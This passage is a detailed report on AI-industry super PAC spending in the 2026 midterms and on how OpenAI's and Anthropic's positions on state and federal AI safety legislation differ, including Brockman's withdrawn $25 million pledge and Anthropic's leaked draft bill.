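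Some OpenAI employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, said he was happy that OpenAI had published it and that he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said it was good news that employees could now show the post to congressional staff. His comment suggests that people in Congress were treating the super PAC as OpenAI's, and that this was causing trouble for employees who wanted stronger rules.

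The dispute continued after the post, even for Wolfe. In July, WIRED reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules for frontier developers. Its founders created it partly to counter Leading the Future. Wolfe, Julie Steele and Gabriel Wu each gave $5,000.

Most of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society and who gave $200,000. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable, and that the group's opposition to Brockman and other technology billionaires made it easy to donate. Fearn adds up his other gifts, including another $200,000 to the pro-Bores super PAC Dream NYC, and arrives at a total of at least $428,000.

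Smaller donors leaned the same way. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees had given $86,000 directly to Bores and 17 had given $93,000 to Scott Wiener, whose 2024 AI safety bill OpenAI's leaders had opposed. It found no employee who had given nearly as much as Brockman.

These donors are not a random sample of OpenAI's staff. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, described them to Mission Local as a subset with strong opinions, money to give and presumably secure jobs. Most employees gave nothing, and some of them may agree with Brockman or not care. The donors also gave far less than he did. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by 30 June, roughly one percent of what Leading the Future's lead committee had raised.

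The donations still complicate the view that the two companies were at war. Dream NYC, which spent about $2.5 million supporting Bores, took money from both Cerón Uribe and Anthropic's Daniel Ziegler. Employees of both companies were funding the same side in the race that the press treated as the main battle between them. Sneha Revanur, president of the AI policy group Encode, interpreted the gifts more favorably to OpenAI, telling Fearn that they suggested its employees felt free to criticize their leaders and even oppose them openly.

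### The second $25 million

Brockman decided to stop giving before WIRED reported on his employees' donations, but the public did not learn of his decision until the autumn. The dates below come mainly from Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, which draws on New York Times and Wall Street Journal reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The Brockmans give Leading the Future $25 million |
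| February 2026 | Leading the Future tells the New York Times that a second $25 million will arrive by the end of March |
| 31 March | The quarter ends without the gift |
| May | Brockman says he disagrees with some of the group's spending; employees press Lehane about it |
| 28 May | Brockman says publicly that the money came from him and his wife, not from OpenAI |
| 1 June | OpenAI publishes its post |
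| About 11 June | Brockman tells staff on Slack that he has no plans to give more |
| 30 September | The New York Times reports the Slack message |

"I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," Brockman wrote to staff, adding that it had become a distraction for them. He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time", which does not rule out later donations. Hashim and Irwin describe third-quarter filings that show no further donation from him.

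Guardrails Alliance credited the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and Lovely also credits the employees. The timing supports this only in part, because the gift was already overdue at the start of April, before the tense meeting with Lehane. Employees may have objected earlier than anyone has reported, and Lehane's February memo suggests that some were already asking about super PACs. Brockman may also have hesitated because he disliked how the group was spending his first gift. The protests in May probably led him to decide against the gift he had been delaying.

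Yildirim quotes a longer version of the message, in which Brockman also wrote that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". If "the ship" meant Leading the Future, Brockman thought he might be able to change the group's course, and he might well be able to, as a donor who is holding back a promised $25 million. He may only have meant the mood at OpenAI. Even if he meant Leading the Future, the influence would be his own and not OpenAI's, though outsiders could hardly be expected to see the difference because he is OpenAI's president.

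The message is also hard to reconcile with a strict separation between him and OpenAI. Ten days earlier, the company had said publicly that his support for Leading the Future was a personal matter. He then said he was ending it because of its effect on OpenAI. This is not dishonest, because a person can spend his own money and still care how it affects his colleagues. But it means the company's problem was a reason for his decision, as Freed would have predicted.

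Neither Brockman nor Leading the Future announced the change. For more than three months, politicians and reporters still expected money that he had decided not to give, and Leading the Future had no reason to correct them. NPR published its "proxy war" headline about eleven days after the Slack message, and in July Fearn was still describing a $50 million commitment.

### Altman's view of the spending

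In early October, Altman told Politico that AI companies' spending on the midterm campaigns was clearly not working. In a Russian translation of the article, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he said he did not think putting money into politics would make people feel better about AI. He added that the industry needed to deal with what really worries people, and that many in it failed to understand this.

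The conservative site Townhall reported the remark under the headline *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). The headline overstates Altman's remark, which was about the public's opinion of AI. A super PAC can fail to make AI popular and still help defeat a candidate, as Leading the Future did with Bores.

Politico reported that Altman was trying to distance himself from the Silicon Valley investors who were spending heavily against strict rules, including through Leading the Future. He was less distant from them than that suggests. The Brockmans had given the group as much as either Andreessen or Horowitz had, so criticism of its big donors also applied to OpenAI's president.

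When Politico asked about Brockman's Slack message, Altman said he had not read it closely, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese transcript of the interview. He said he no longer gave to any political candidate because AI had become so political and OpenAI was working more with the public sector. That public-sector work may also help explain OpenAI's own restraint, since federal contractors are barred from giving to super PACs. The ban would not have stopped OpenAI from funding a nonprofit's public education work, but Lehane had ruled that out too.

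The interviewer also raised the political activity of Anthropic's founders and asked about spending on both sides. Altman said he did not know how to stop the arms race and did not have the power to. He had no say over Anthropic's money or Andreessen Horowitz's. He presumably had some influence over Brockman, but Brockman had decided to stop almost four months earlier.

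## The objection that both sides are buying influence

Some critics see one industry funding both sides of an argument about its own rules, and this worries them more than who wins the arms race Altman described. Micah Lasher appealed to the same concern in his election-night message to "the two big AI companies".

The advertisements give these critics some support. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate promoted Ben McAdams as someone who "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas its Republican affiliate called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience when they backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas.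 None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

If the networks had wanted voters to decide how the government should regulate AI, they would presumably have mentioned regulation more often in their advertisements. An advertisement about another subject can still help a candidate win, and the candidate can easily find out who paid for it.

### The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million

The Campaign Legal Center made the fullest version of this objection in its September study. The center uses "Big AI" to mean a very small group of companies, executives and investors who profit from AI and so have a financial interest in how the government regulates it. By that definition, Anthropic belongs in the same group as Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, whatever laws each of them prefers. The center argues that when an industry's biggest players dominate the debate about their own regulation, they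 drown out everyone else, as oil and drug companies have done for decades. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area.

The center puts the group's gifts to super PACs and "dark money" nonprofits at more than $180 million. It most likely reached that figure by adding two amounts. Leading the Future told Axios in April that its network had raised more than $140 million, and Anthropic's two gifts total $40 million.

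Another calculation gives almost the same total. Leading the Future's super PACs had disclosed about $76 million in gifts from their main backers, and *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) puts Meta's spending on state-level super PACs at $65 million. Adding Anthropic's $40 million brings the total to about $181 million.

Both calculations are guesses, but neither reaches the total without Anthropic's restricted gifts. The center also names Anthropic as a donor, and the company has announced no other political gifts of that size. The total therefore almost certainly includes the $40 million, so more than a fifth of what the center calls "an open effort to elect candidates" came with terms that forbid using it to elect candidates. If the center relied on Leading the Future's own claim, the remaining $140 million is also too high, because it probably includes pledges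 that donors never paid.

The center also names OpenAI as a donor, although the company says it has given nothing to super PACs, and no known filing contradicts that.

These errors weaken the center's claim about elections more than its claim about influence. A company that spends $40 million on public education about AI policy is still trying to shape the rules it will have to follow, and $76 million from a handful of people is a large sum by itself.

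### Super PACs that serve one industry

Claypool works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that also wants stricter campaign finance rules. He uses the term "corporate supremacist" for super PACs that put the interests of their business backers above those of either party or any candidate. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, was the model. His figures cover companies' donations to federal committees through the first quarter of 2026.

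| Single-industry super PAC | Industry behind it | Companies' gifts to it | Companies' gifts to all federal committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Cryptocurrency | $82 million | $189 million |
| Leading the Future | Big Tech and AI | $50 million | $60 million |
| Win for America | Online betting | $43 million | $46 million |

These industries supplied 57 percent of the $517 million that all corporations had reported giving. By August the corporate total had reached $650 million, according to Public Citizen.

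On this view, AI companies and their investors were copying a method that works just as well when the donors aren't feuding. FanDuel and DraftKings compete for the same gamblers, yet each gave $19.5 million to Win for America. But this comparison also counts against treating the AI money as a single block, because the betting companies could share a super PAC since they wanted the same things from politicians, while Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future wanted different things.

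Claypool's corporate category fits Leading the Future well but Public First less well. He mentions Anthropic's first $20 million but leaves it out of his totals because it does not appear in federal filings. He counts the Brockmans' $25 million as personal but Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million as corporate, although Leading the Future attributed the $50 million to the firm's two founders. A voter worried about the industry's influence has little reason to care whether the money is corporate or personal.

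### Delaware companies and unnamed donors

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors but reveal little about whom they pay. On 5 May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to conceal how they spend their money. The center summarizes the complaint in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*.

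According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission paid 94.4 percent, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertisements. Both companies gave mail centers as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

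A committee must report whom it pays and for what. In the center's reading of the law, a committee cannot meet that requirement by paying a shell company that then hires the real suppliers, so the case depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge do real work. The center thinks it "inconceivable" that such new and obscure companies could provide everything from advertising production to consulting. It suggests that the real suppliers may have wanted to avoid being seen with an unpopular cause, or with a network that works for both parties. Most political consultants work for only one party, and politicians can punish those who work for the other.

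Leading the Future has told Wired that its tactics are legal. Bot Mutiny reports that by late October, Think Big had paid its company $21.3 million and American Mission had paid $17.4 million. The FEC did not have enough members to act on the complaint. The center has filed similar complaints against a super PAC with no known connection to AI and against a Texas congressional candidate, so the practice is not unique to the AI industry.

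Public First's super PACs have the opposite problem, since most of their money comes from a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In April, Transformer pointed out that Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit known to be passing money to super PACs. In an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, Brad Carson said the donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but nobody outside the group can check this.

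Knowing who paid for an advertisement is more useful to voters deciding how far to trust it than knowing which firm produced it. By that measure, Public First is less open about its election money than Leading the Future, although Public First's arrangement is legal and Leading the Future's may not be.

The secrecy also makes it harder for Public First to answer critics who say one industry pays for both sides. That is plainly true of Leading the Future, but it may not be true of Public First, which has raised more than $60 million from donors other than Anthropic. Those donors might be AI researchers, wealthy philanthropists or people with no connection to the industry, and Public First could settle the question by naming them.

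Public First Action's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told Transformer that the group was promoting the public's demand for AI safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". That is a reason to oppose Leading the Future, but it does not justify keeping Public First Action's donors anonymous.

### The pledge against Leading the Future

Campaigners against AI money in elections have mostly targeted one network, Leading the Future. In April the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations asked several Democrats in Congress, including Yvette Clarke and Josh Gottheimer, to disavow its endorsement. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) objects to the super PAC's links to Trump and its support for overriding state laws that protect children. In June another group launched a website that tracks only Leading the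 Future's spending, as described in Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026).

The organizers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, recruited more than 50 groups to back a pledge to reject Leading the Future's support. The groups include the climate organization Sunrise, the progressive network Indivisible, and End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan have signed the pledge.

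A candidate cannot stop a super PAC from spending, so the pledge mostly commits signers to denouncing it. Denouncing it could still hurt the super PAC if its support began to lose candidates votes. Casar said in October that the effort to make the super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group, was having an effect, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026).

QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* calls Leading the Future "the worst of the worst" because of its size, its Trump megadonors and its agenda. The argument from size is weaker than it looks. Leading the Future is the largest AI super PAC, but Public First Action says it has raised a comparable sum, though much less of that has reached super PACs. The argument about donors is partly right, since the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., but Public First also supports Republicans allied with Trump. The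 agenda is the real reason, because most of these groups want stricter AI laws and Leading the Future has spent much of its money opposing people who would write them.

The campaign's slogans are broader than its demands. The petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, asks politicians to refuse money from only one AI super PAC. Voters of Tomorrow, a youth group in the coalition, says it does not want elections to become "proxy wars between AI companies", a complaint that applies equally to Anthropic.

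QuitGPT also says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. The donors on record were OpenAI's president and a co-founder of Palantir, and the co-founder gave about a third of one percent of the money.

Voters may object to AI super PACs on both sides, even if campaigners don't. Bot Mutiny cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign. Guardrails Alliance, itself an AI super PAC, commissioned the poll.

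A broader pledge may be coming. In November the progressive group Our Revolution promised to hold every 2028 presidential candidate to a Democratic National Committee pledge on dark money, and to track which of them stay silent when super PACs spend on their behalf (Common Dreams' *Our Revolution Welcomes DNC Dark Money Pledge* (2026)). A rule about undisclosed money would probably affect Public First more than a rule aimed at Leading the Future does.

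### Leaving the field to the other side

Public First's supporters say that somebody has to oppose Leading the Future. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000, told Transformer that he wanted to "counteract" as much of the industry's political spending as he could, and that the "OpenAI/a16z PAC" particularly motivated him. Public First's organizers told Axios that their surge in donations reflected a backlash against spending to defeat candidates who favor regulation.

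The dates support this defense. Leading the Future had already raised $50 million when Anthropic made its first donation. Staying out on principle would have left the campaign finance system unchanged and made it easier for Leading the Future to get its way.

However, the same reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. Leading the Future's backers can say that they were responding to Anthropic's support for state laws, and each side can point to the other's latest donation. The reasoning also doesn't justify keeping donors anonymous. Transformer reports that Carson has said his group needs less money than its rival because the public agrees with it. If he is right, the group could probably do without the donors who would leave if it named them.

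### Whether the two sides' aims excuse the money

A second defense is that treating the two networks as one industry buying influence is misleading because they want very different laws. Oil companies have mostly spent money to avoid regulation, whereas Anthropic gave money to a group that wants the government to regulate companies like it. Even if David Sacks is right that such rules would also help Anthropic, Americans would live under different laws depending on which network prevailed.

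In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the goal might be to buy "a few friends in Congress", because a few members can sometimes stop a bill. That motive could apply to both sides, though for nearly opposite ends. Leading the Future could use such friends to block strict safety rules, and Public First could use them to block a federal law overriding state laws.

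This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the contest hardly matters, but a poor one to the complaint about how the two sides pay for it. If Leading the Future's donors had sent most of their money through a nonprofit to keep their names secret, Public First's supporters would surely object, and rightly. People who want stricter AI laws can therefore support Public First's aims and still think it should name its donors. The objection that a few very rich people have so much more say than everyone else also applies to both networks, whatever they spend the money on.

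### What the proposed reforms would change

The writer Molly White, who tracks crypto and AI spending, calls the two industries "just the newest entrants" in a system designed to allow such spending (White). If so, shaming one super PAC will do less than changing the rules. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure, better enforcement of the separation between super PACs and candidates, and an end to the legal framework that permits unlimited spending.

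Disclosure is the easiest of these to achieve. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court held by 8 votes to 1 that the government may require political spenders to name their donors, so Congress could act without the Court overturning a precedent. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports such laws, says the DISCLOSE Act would make every group that spends on federal campaigns reveal its major donors. That would probably have revealed who was behind Public First Action's transfers. It would have done much less about Lantern and Summit Ridge, where the center's complaint is that the super PACs broke an existing rule, which the FEC needs enough members to enforce.

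The courts have been moving away from the second reform. In June the Supreme Court struck down limits on how far political parties may coordinate their spending with candidates, according to Common Dreams' *'A Disaster for Democracy'*. The ruling concerned parties rather than super PACs, but it suggests the justices are unlikely to welcome stricter coordination rules.

Limiting the size of gifts would change the most. Claypool supports an Abolish Super PACs Act and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. Maine's voters have approved a $5,000 cap on individual gifts to super PACs, and a federal appeals court heard arguments on the cap on 29 July (Mohapatra, 2026). Under a federal cap of that size, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could have given Leading the Future a few tens of thousands of dollars between them, instead of $75 million, and Amodei could not have given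 Public First $1 million. But a company could still pay a nonprofit to run ads about AI that mention no candidate, which is close to what Anthropic says it did.

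## How far the two companies differ on regulation

Under the terms of the gifts, Anthropic's $40 million could fund arguments about AI policy but not candidates. The gifts were therefore a move against OpenAI only to the extent that the two companies wanted different policies. In February 2026 they disagreed mostly about whether states should make rules for frontier developers before Congress does, and about how strong a federal law must be to replace the states' rules. By December they had moved closer on both questions. They still disagreed most clearly about whether the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, a power Anthropic had not asked for in its February announcement.

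### Positions on six measures

| Measure | What it does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 (failed) | Would have paused state AI regulation for ten years | Supported it | Opposed it in June 2025 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Warned California against inconsistent rules in August 2025; by June 2026 wanted a federal law built on it | Endorsed it in September 2025 |
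| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | Sets similar rules | Supported it at signing; by June 2026 wanted a federal law built on it | Supported it at signing |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws | No position in its June 2026 blueprint | No position in its 2026 donation announcements |
| SB 3444, Illinois, introduced February 2026 | Would limit developers' liability for AI catastrophes | Backed it by April 2026; dropped it by early June | Opposed it in April 2026 |
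| SB 315, Illinois, July 2026 | Adds annual outside audits to rules like California's | Endorsed it in spring 2026 | Suggested amendments in May 2026 and supported it |

OpenAI asked for preemption several months before the Senate voted on the moratorium. In its March 2025 proposals for President Trump's AI action plan, the company urged the federal government to override state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). OpenAI proposed no federal rules to replace them. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told The Verge that the proposal confused him.

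Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025, arguing that AI was changing too fast for such a long pause. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the company has held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes "a very strong federal standard" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

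OpenAI changed its approach after the moratorium failed. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a comparable federal agreement or the European Union's code of practice for AI. It warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from "inconsistent standards" that burdened their US competitors. PYMNTS called this a turnaround, because OpenAI had long wanted Washington to override the states.

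The turnaround was modest, because a company that had signed the European code would have needed to do little more to comply with the kind of California law OpenAI was describing. The warning about China was also a weak reason to prefer a federal law, since companies in China are no more likely to follow a federal law than a state one.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month. The bill resembled a proposal the company had published that summer, under which each developer would choose how careful to be, write and publish its own safety framework, and release test results with each new model. PPC Land reports that enforcement would have focused on false statements about compliance.

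New York's RAISE Act requires much the same. The version legislators first passed also required outside audits, but that requirement was removed during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, both companies told the New York Times that they supported it and also wanted a federal law. So by February they had no public disagreement about the law, although Leading the Future was trying to defeat its co-author.

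Neither company took a position on Trump's order against state AI laws in its main policy statements of 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, praised a later order on AI security but did not mention the order on state laws. The companies' general positions still suggest different views of it. The order set out to weaken state laws before Congress had written a replacement, which is incompatible with Anthropic's condition. OpenAI had asked for something similar to the order in March 2025.

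### The difference in February 2026

In its February announcement, Anthropic opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". OpenAI set no condition as precise, but its letter to Newsom and its earlier request suggest that it cared more about uniform rules than about strict ones.

If Congress had copied SB 53 into federal law that month and overridden every state law on the same subject, OpenAI would have gained a single set of rules that it could already meet. Anthropic would have had to oppose the bill under its own condition, because the bill would have been no stronger than SB 53. If Congress had done nothing, Anthropic would have left each state free to write its own rules, while OpenAI wanted states to accept standards that already existed elsewhere.

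The companies were closer on what the rules should contain. Both accepted that frontier developers should publish how they handle severe risks, and Anthropic was not yet asking for much more. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation". Anthropic's February priorities also included targeted regulation of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the company did not specify what that regulation would require.

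Andreessen Horowitz has long campaigned against state AI laws, so reporters who wrote of a fight over whether to regulate AI at all described its views more accurately than OpenAI's.

### Chip exports and liability

The two companies disagree over state laws, but both support export controls to keep advanced chips from America's rivals. Anthropic made controls on AI chips one of its four priorities in February, and in July it also asked for tighter controls on the equipment used to make them. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for stronger export controls and an end to "known loopholes", and described America's lead in computing power as a safety matter. Anthropic has put more emphasis than OpenAI on distillation attacks.

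By contrast, the companies clashed openly over liability two months after Anthropic's first donation. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February, according to PPC Land. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability if its model caused the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would cover such harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the model had helped someone make or use.

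The protection had two conditions, one of which was that the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If a developer met both, people harmed by its carelessness could not hold it liable, even though these cases had the most victims.

OpenAI backed the bill. In April, Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told reporters that his company opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). "All" is an exaggeration, since a reckless developer would still have been liable, but the bill would have removed much of the financial reason to be careful.

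According to Transformer, OpenAI had dropped its support for SB 3444 by early June, after some of its employees objected, and endorsed SB 315 instead. It also wrote in the June blueprint that the law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". That wording leaves room for safe harbors with conditions. SB 3444 had conditions, so its supporters could say it was not a blanket safe harbor.

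Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that complying with a federal law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption against liability under state law. If a family sued a developer, either side could still use the developer's compliance record as evidence, and a court would decide how much weight to give it.

### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI calls its newer approach to state laws "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws first and Congress then adopts the shared version nationally. Gizmodo, citing Politico, describes the same plan as a state-by-state lobbying effort to make the rules as favorable to the company as possible. Both descriptions can be true, because a company that helps write the early state laws also influences the federal law that copies them.

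Illinois's SB 315 is the strictest of the three state laws that OpenAI wants Congress to copy. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Like the California and New York laws, it requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also hire an independent auditor annually, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

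The audits begin in 2028, and neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also goes further in protecting employees who report problems. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to do so and send them monthly updates on what it has done. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

An auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own published framework, so a company that promised little and kept its promises could pass.

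Much of the technology industry lobbied against SB 315, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. CNHI reports that Anthropic was one of several parties whose recommendations shaped amendments in May. The amendments clarified who may carry out an audit, after one senator complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from doing it. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would make subjective judgments without a national standard.

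In its blueprint, OpenAI called the three state laws the "foundation" of a federal one and proposed adding to them, mainly by giving a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI would recommend safety measures but would have no power to "approve or block deployments". Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

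OpenAI also proposed a deadline for each test. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. A government could therefore reduce testing by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

In exchange, Congress would override state laws covering the same risks. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz, who often criticizes AI companies' policy proposals, thought this might be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good. The blueprint was also well timed. OpenAI published it on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and two members of Congress released a draft federal bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

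In July, Chris Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states could create "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. He said those laws should share three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would risk "policy creep". He also said states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks, because he thought federal experts could do both better.

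Lehane has a point about technical reviews. Few state agencies could test whether a frontier model can help design a biological weapon, and they lack access to the classified information that would help. But his principle would also discourage states from passing rules stronger than those OpenAI had already accepted.

In March 2025 OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state laws and offered no rules to replace them. By June 2026 it wanted states to act before Congress and had proposed federal rules in some detail. The failure of the moratorium probably explains much of this change, since a company that wants uniform rules and cannot get them from Congress has a good reason to encourage states to copy each other.

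The new approach has also exposed OpenAI to an accusation usually made against Anthropic. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that the company endorsed four more California bills on 9 September, and calls the strategy a "regulatory moat" that favors large, established companies. OpenAI can reply, as Amodei did to David Sacks about SB 53, that such laws can exempt smaller developers, but its reply would have the same weakness as Amodei's.

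### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published its own proposals on 10 June, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The Advanced AI Framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but almost no sales. The rules would address four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

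A covered developer would test its models for these dangers and publish an overall risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the company's most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's risk estimates.

Anthropic's framework would have an evaluator assess whether the model is dangerous, which is a more demanding check than the one in Illinois, where an SB 315 auditor assesses whether the company did what it promised.

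Under Anthropic's proposal, if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the developer's safeguards in place, a government agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. Anthropic left open how much power the agency should have to impose these measures by itself. One option would require the agency to sue and let a court decide, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Another would limit it to acting on a list of specific violations, so that officials could not act on their own opinion of the risk.

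Anthropic also made its condition for preemption stricter. In February it had asked for a federal law with "stronger safeguards" than the states had. In June it said Congress should not override any state law until federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it said, Congress should override only state rules on specific matters, such as testing models for catastrophic risks, and courts should settle any ambiguity in the states' favor. Without such a federal law, Anthropic wanted states to keep "full authority to legislate".

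Anthropic's framework would support a state's right to pass a law letting its attorney general block a dangerous model while Congress was still debating. Lehane would probably call such a law policy creep.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Four months later, a draft of Anthropic's own federal bill made the company's condition look less firm. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Anthropic had been showing it to congressional offices, and a spokesperson told Politico that it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

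Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced that bill in July as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). In June, they had released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft combined transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification with a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

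The June draft had not fully satisfied safety advocates either. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws.

Under Anthropic's draft, an independent evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would have to petition a federal court. It could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

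The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm that might follow from leaving the model available. This omission is serious because the power to block a model is meant to prevent that harm. Cimino later said that Anthropic wanted the court to act quickly in an emergency.

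The draft was weaker on evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own qualifications, and the companies they examined could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had called this danger "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. The October draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators.

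Anthropic's draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which the company had supported. Hashim reports that its preemption rules were mostly similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, but would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

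Anthropic could argue that the draft met its February condition, because federal power to block models goes beyond the disclosure rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft did not meet the stricter condition from June. Its evaluators would certify themselves, which falls short of the strongest measures in a framework that proposed official standards for evaluators and raised the possibility of licensing.

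Cimino replied that the draft put some of the company's ideas into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that did not limit regulation. He conceded the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Among other changes, he wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators.

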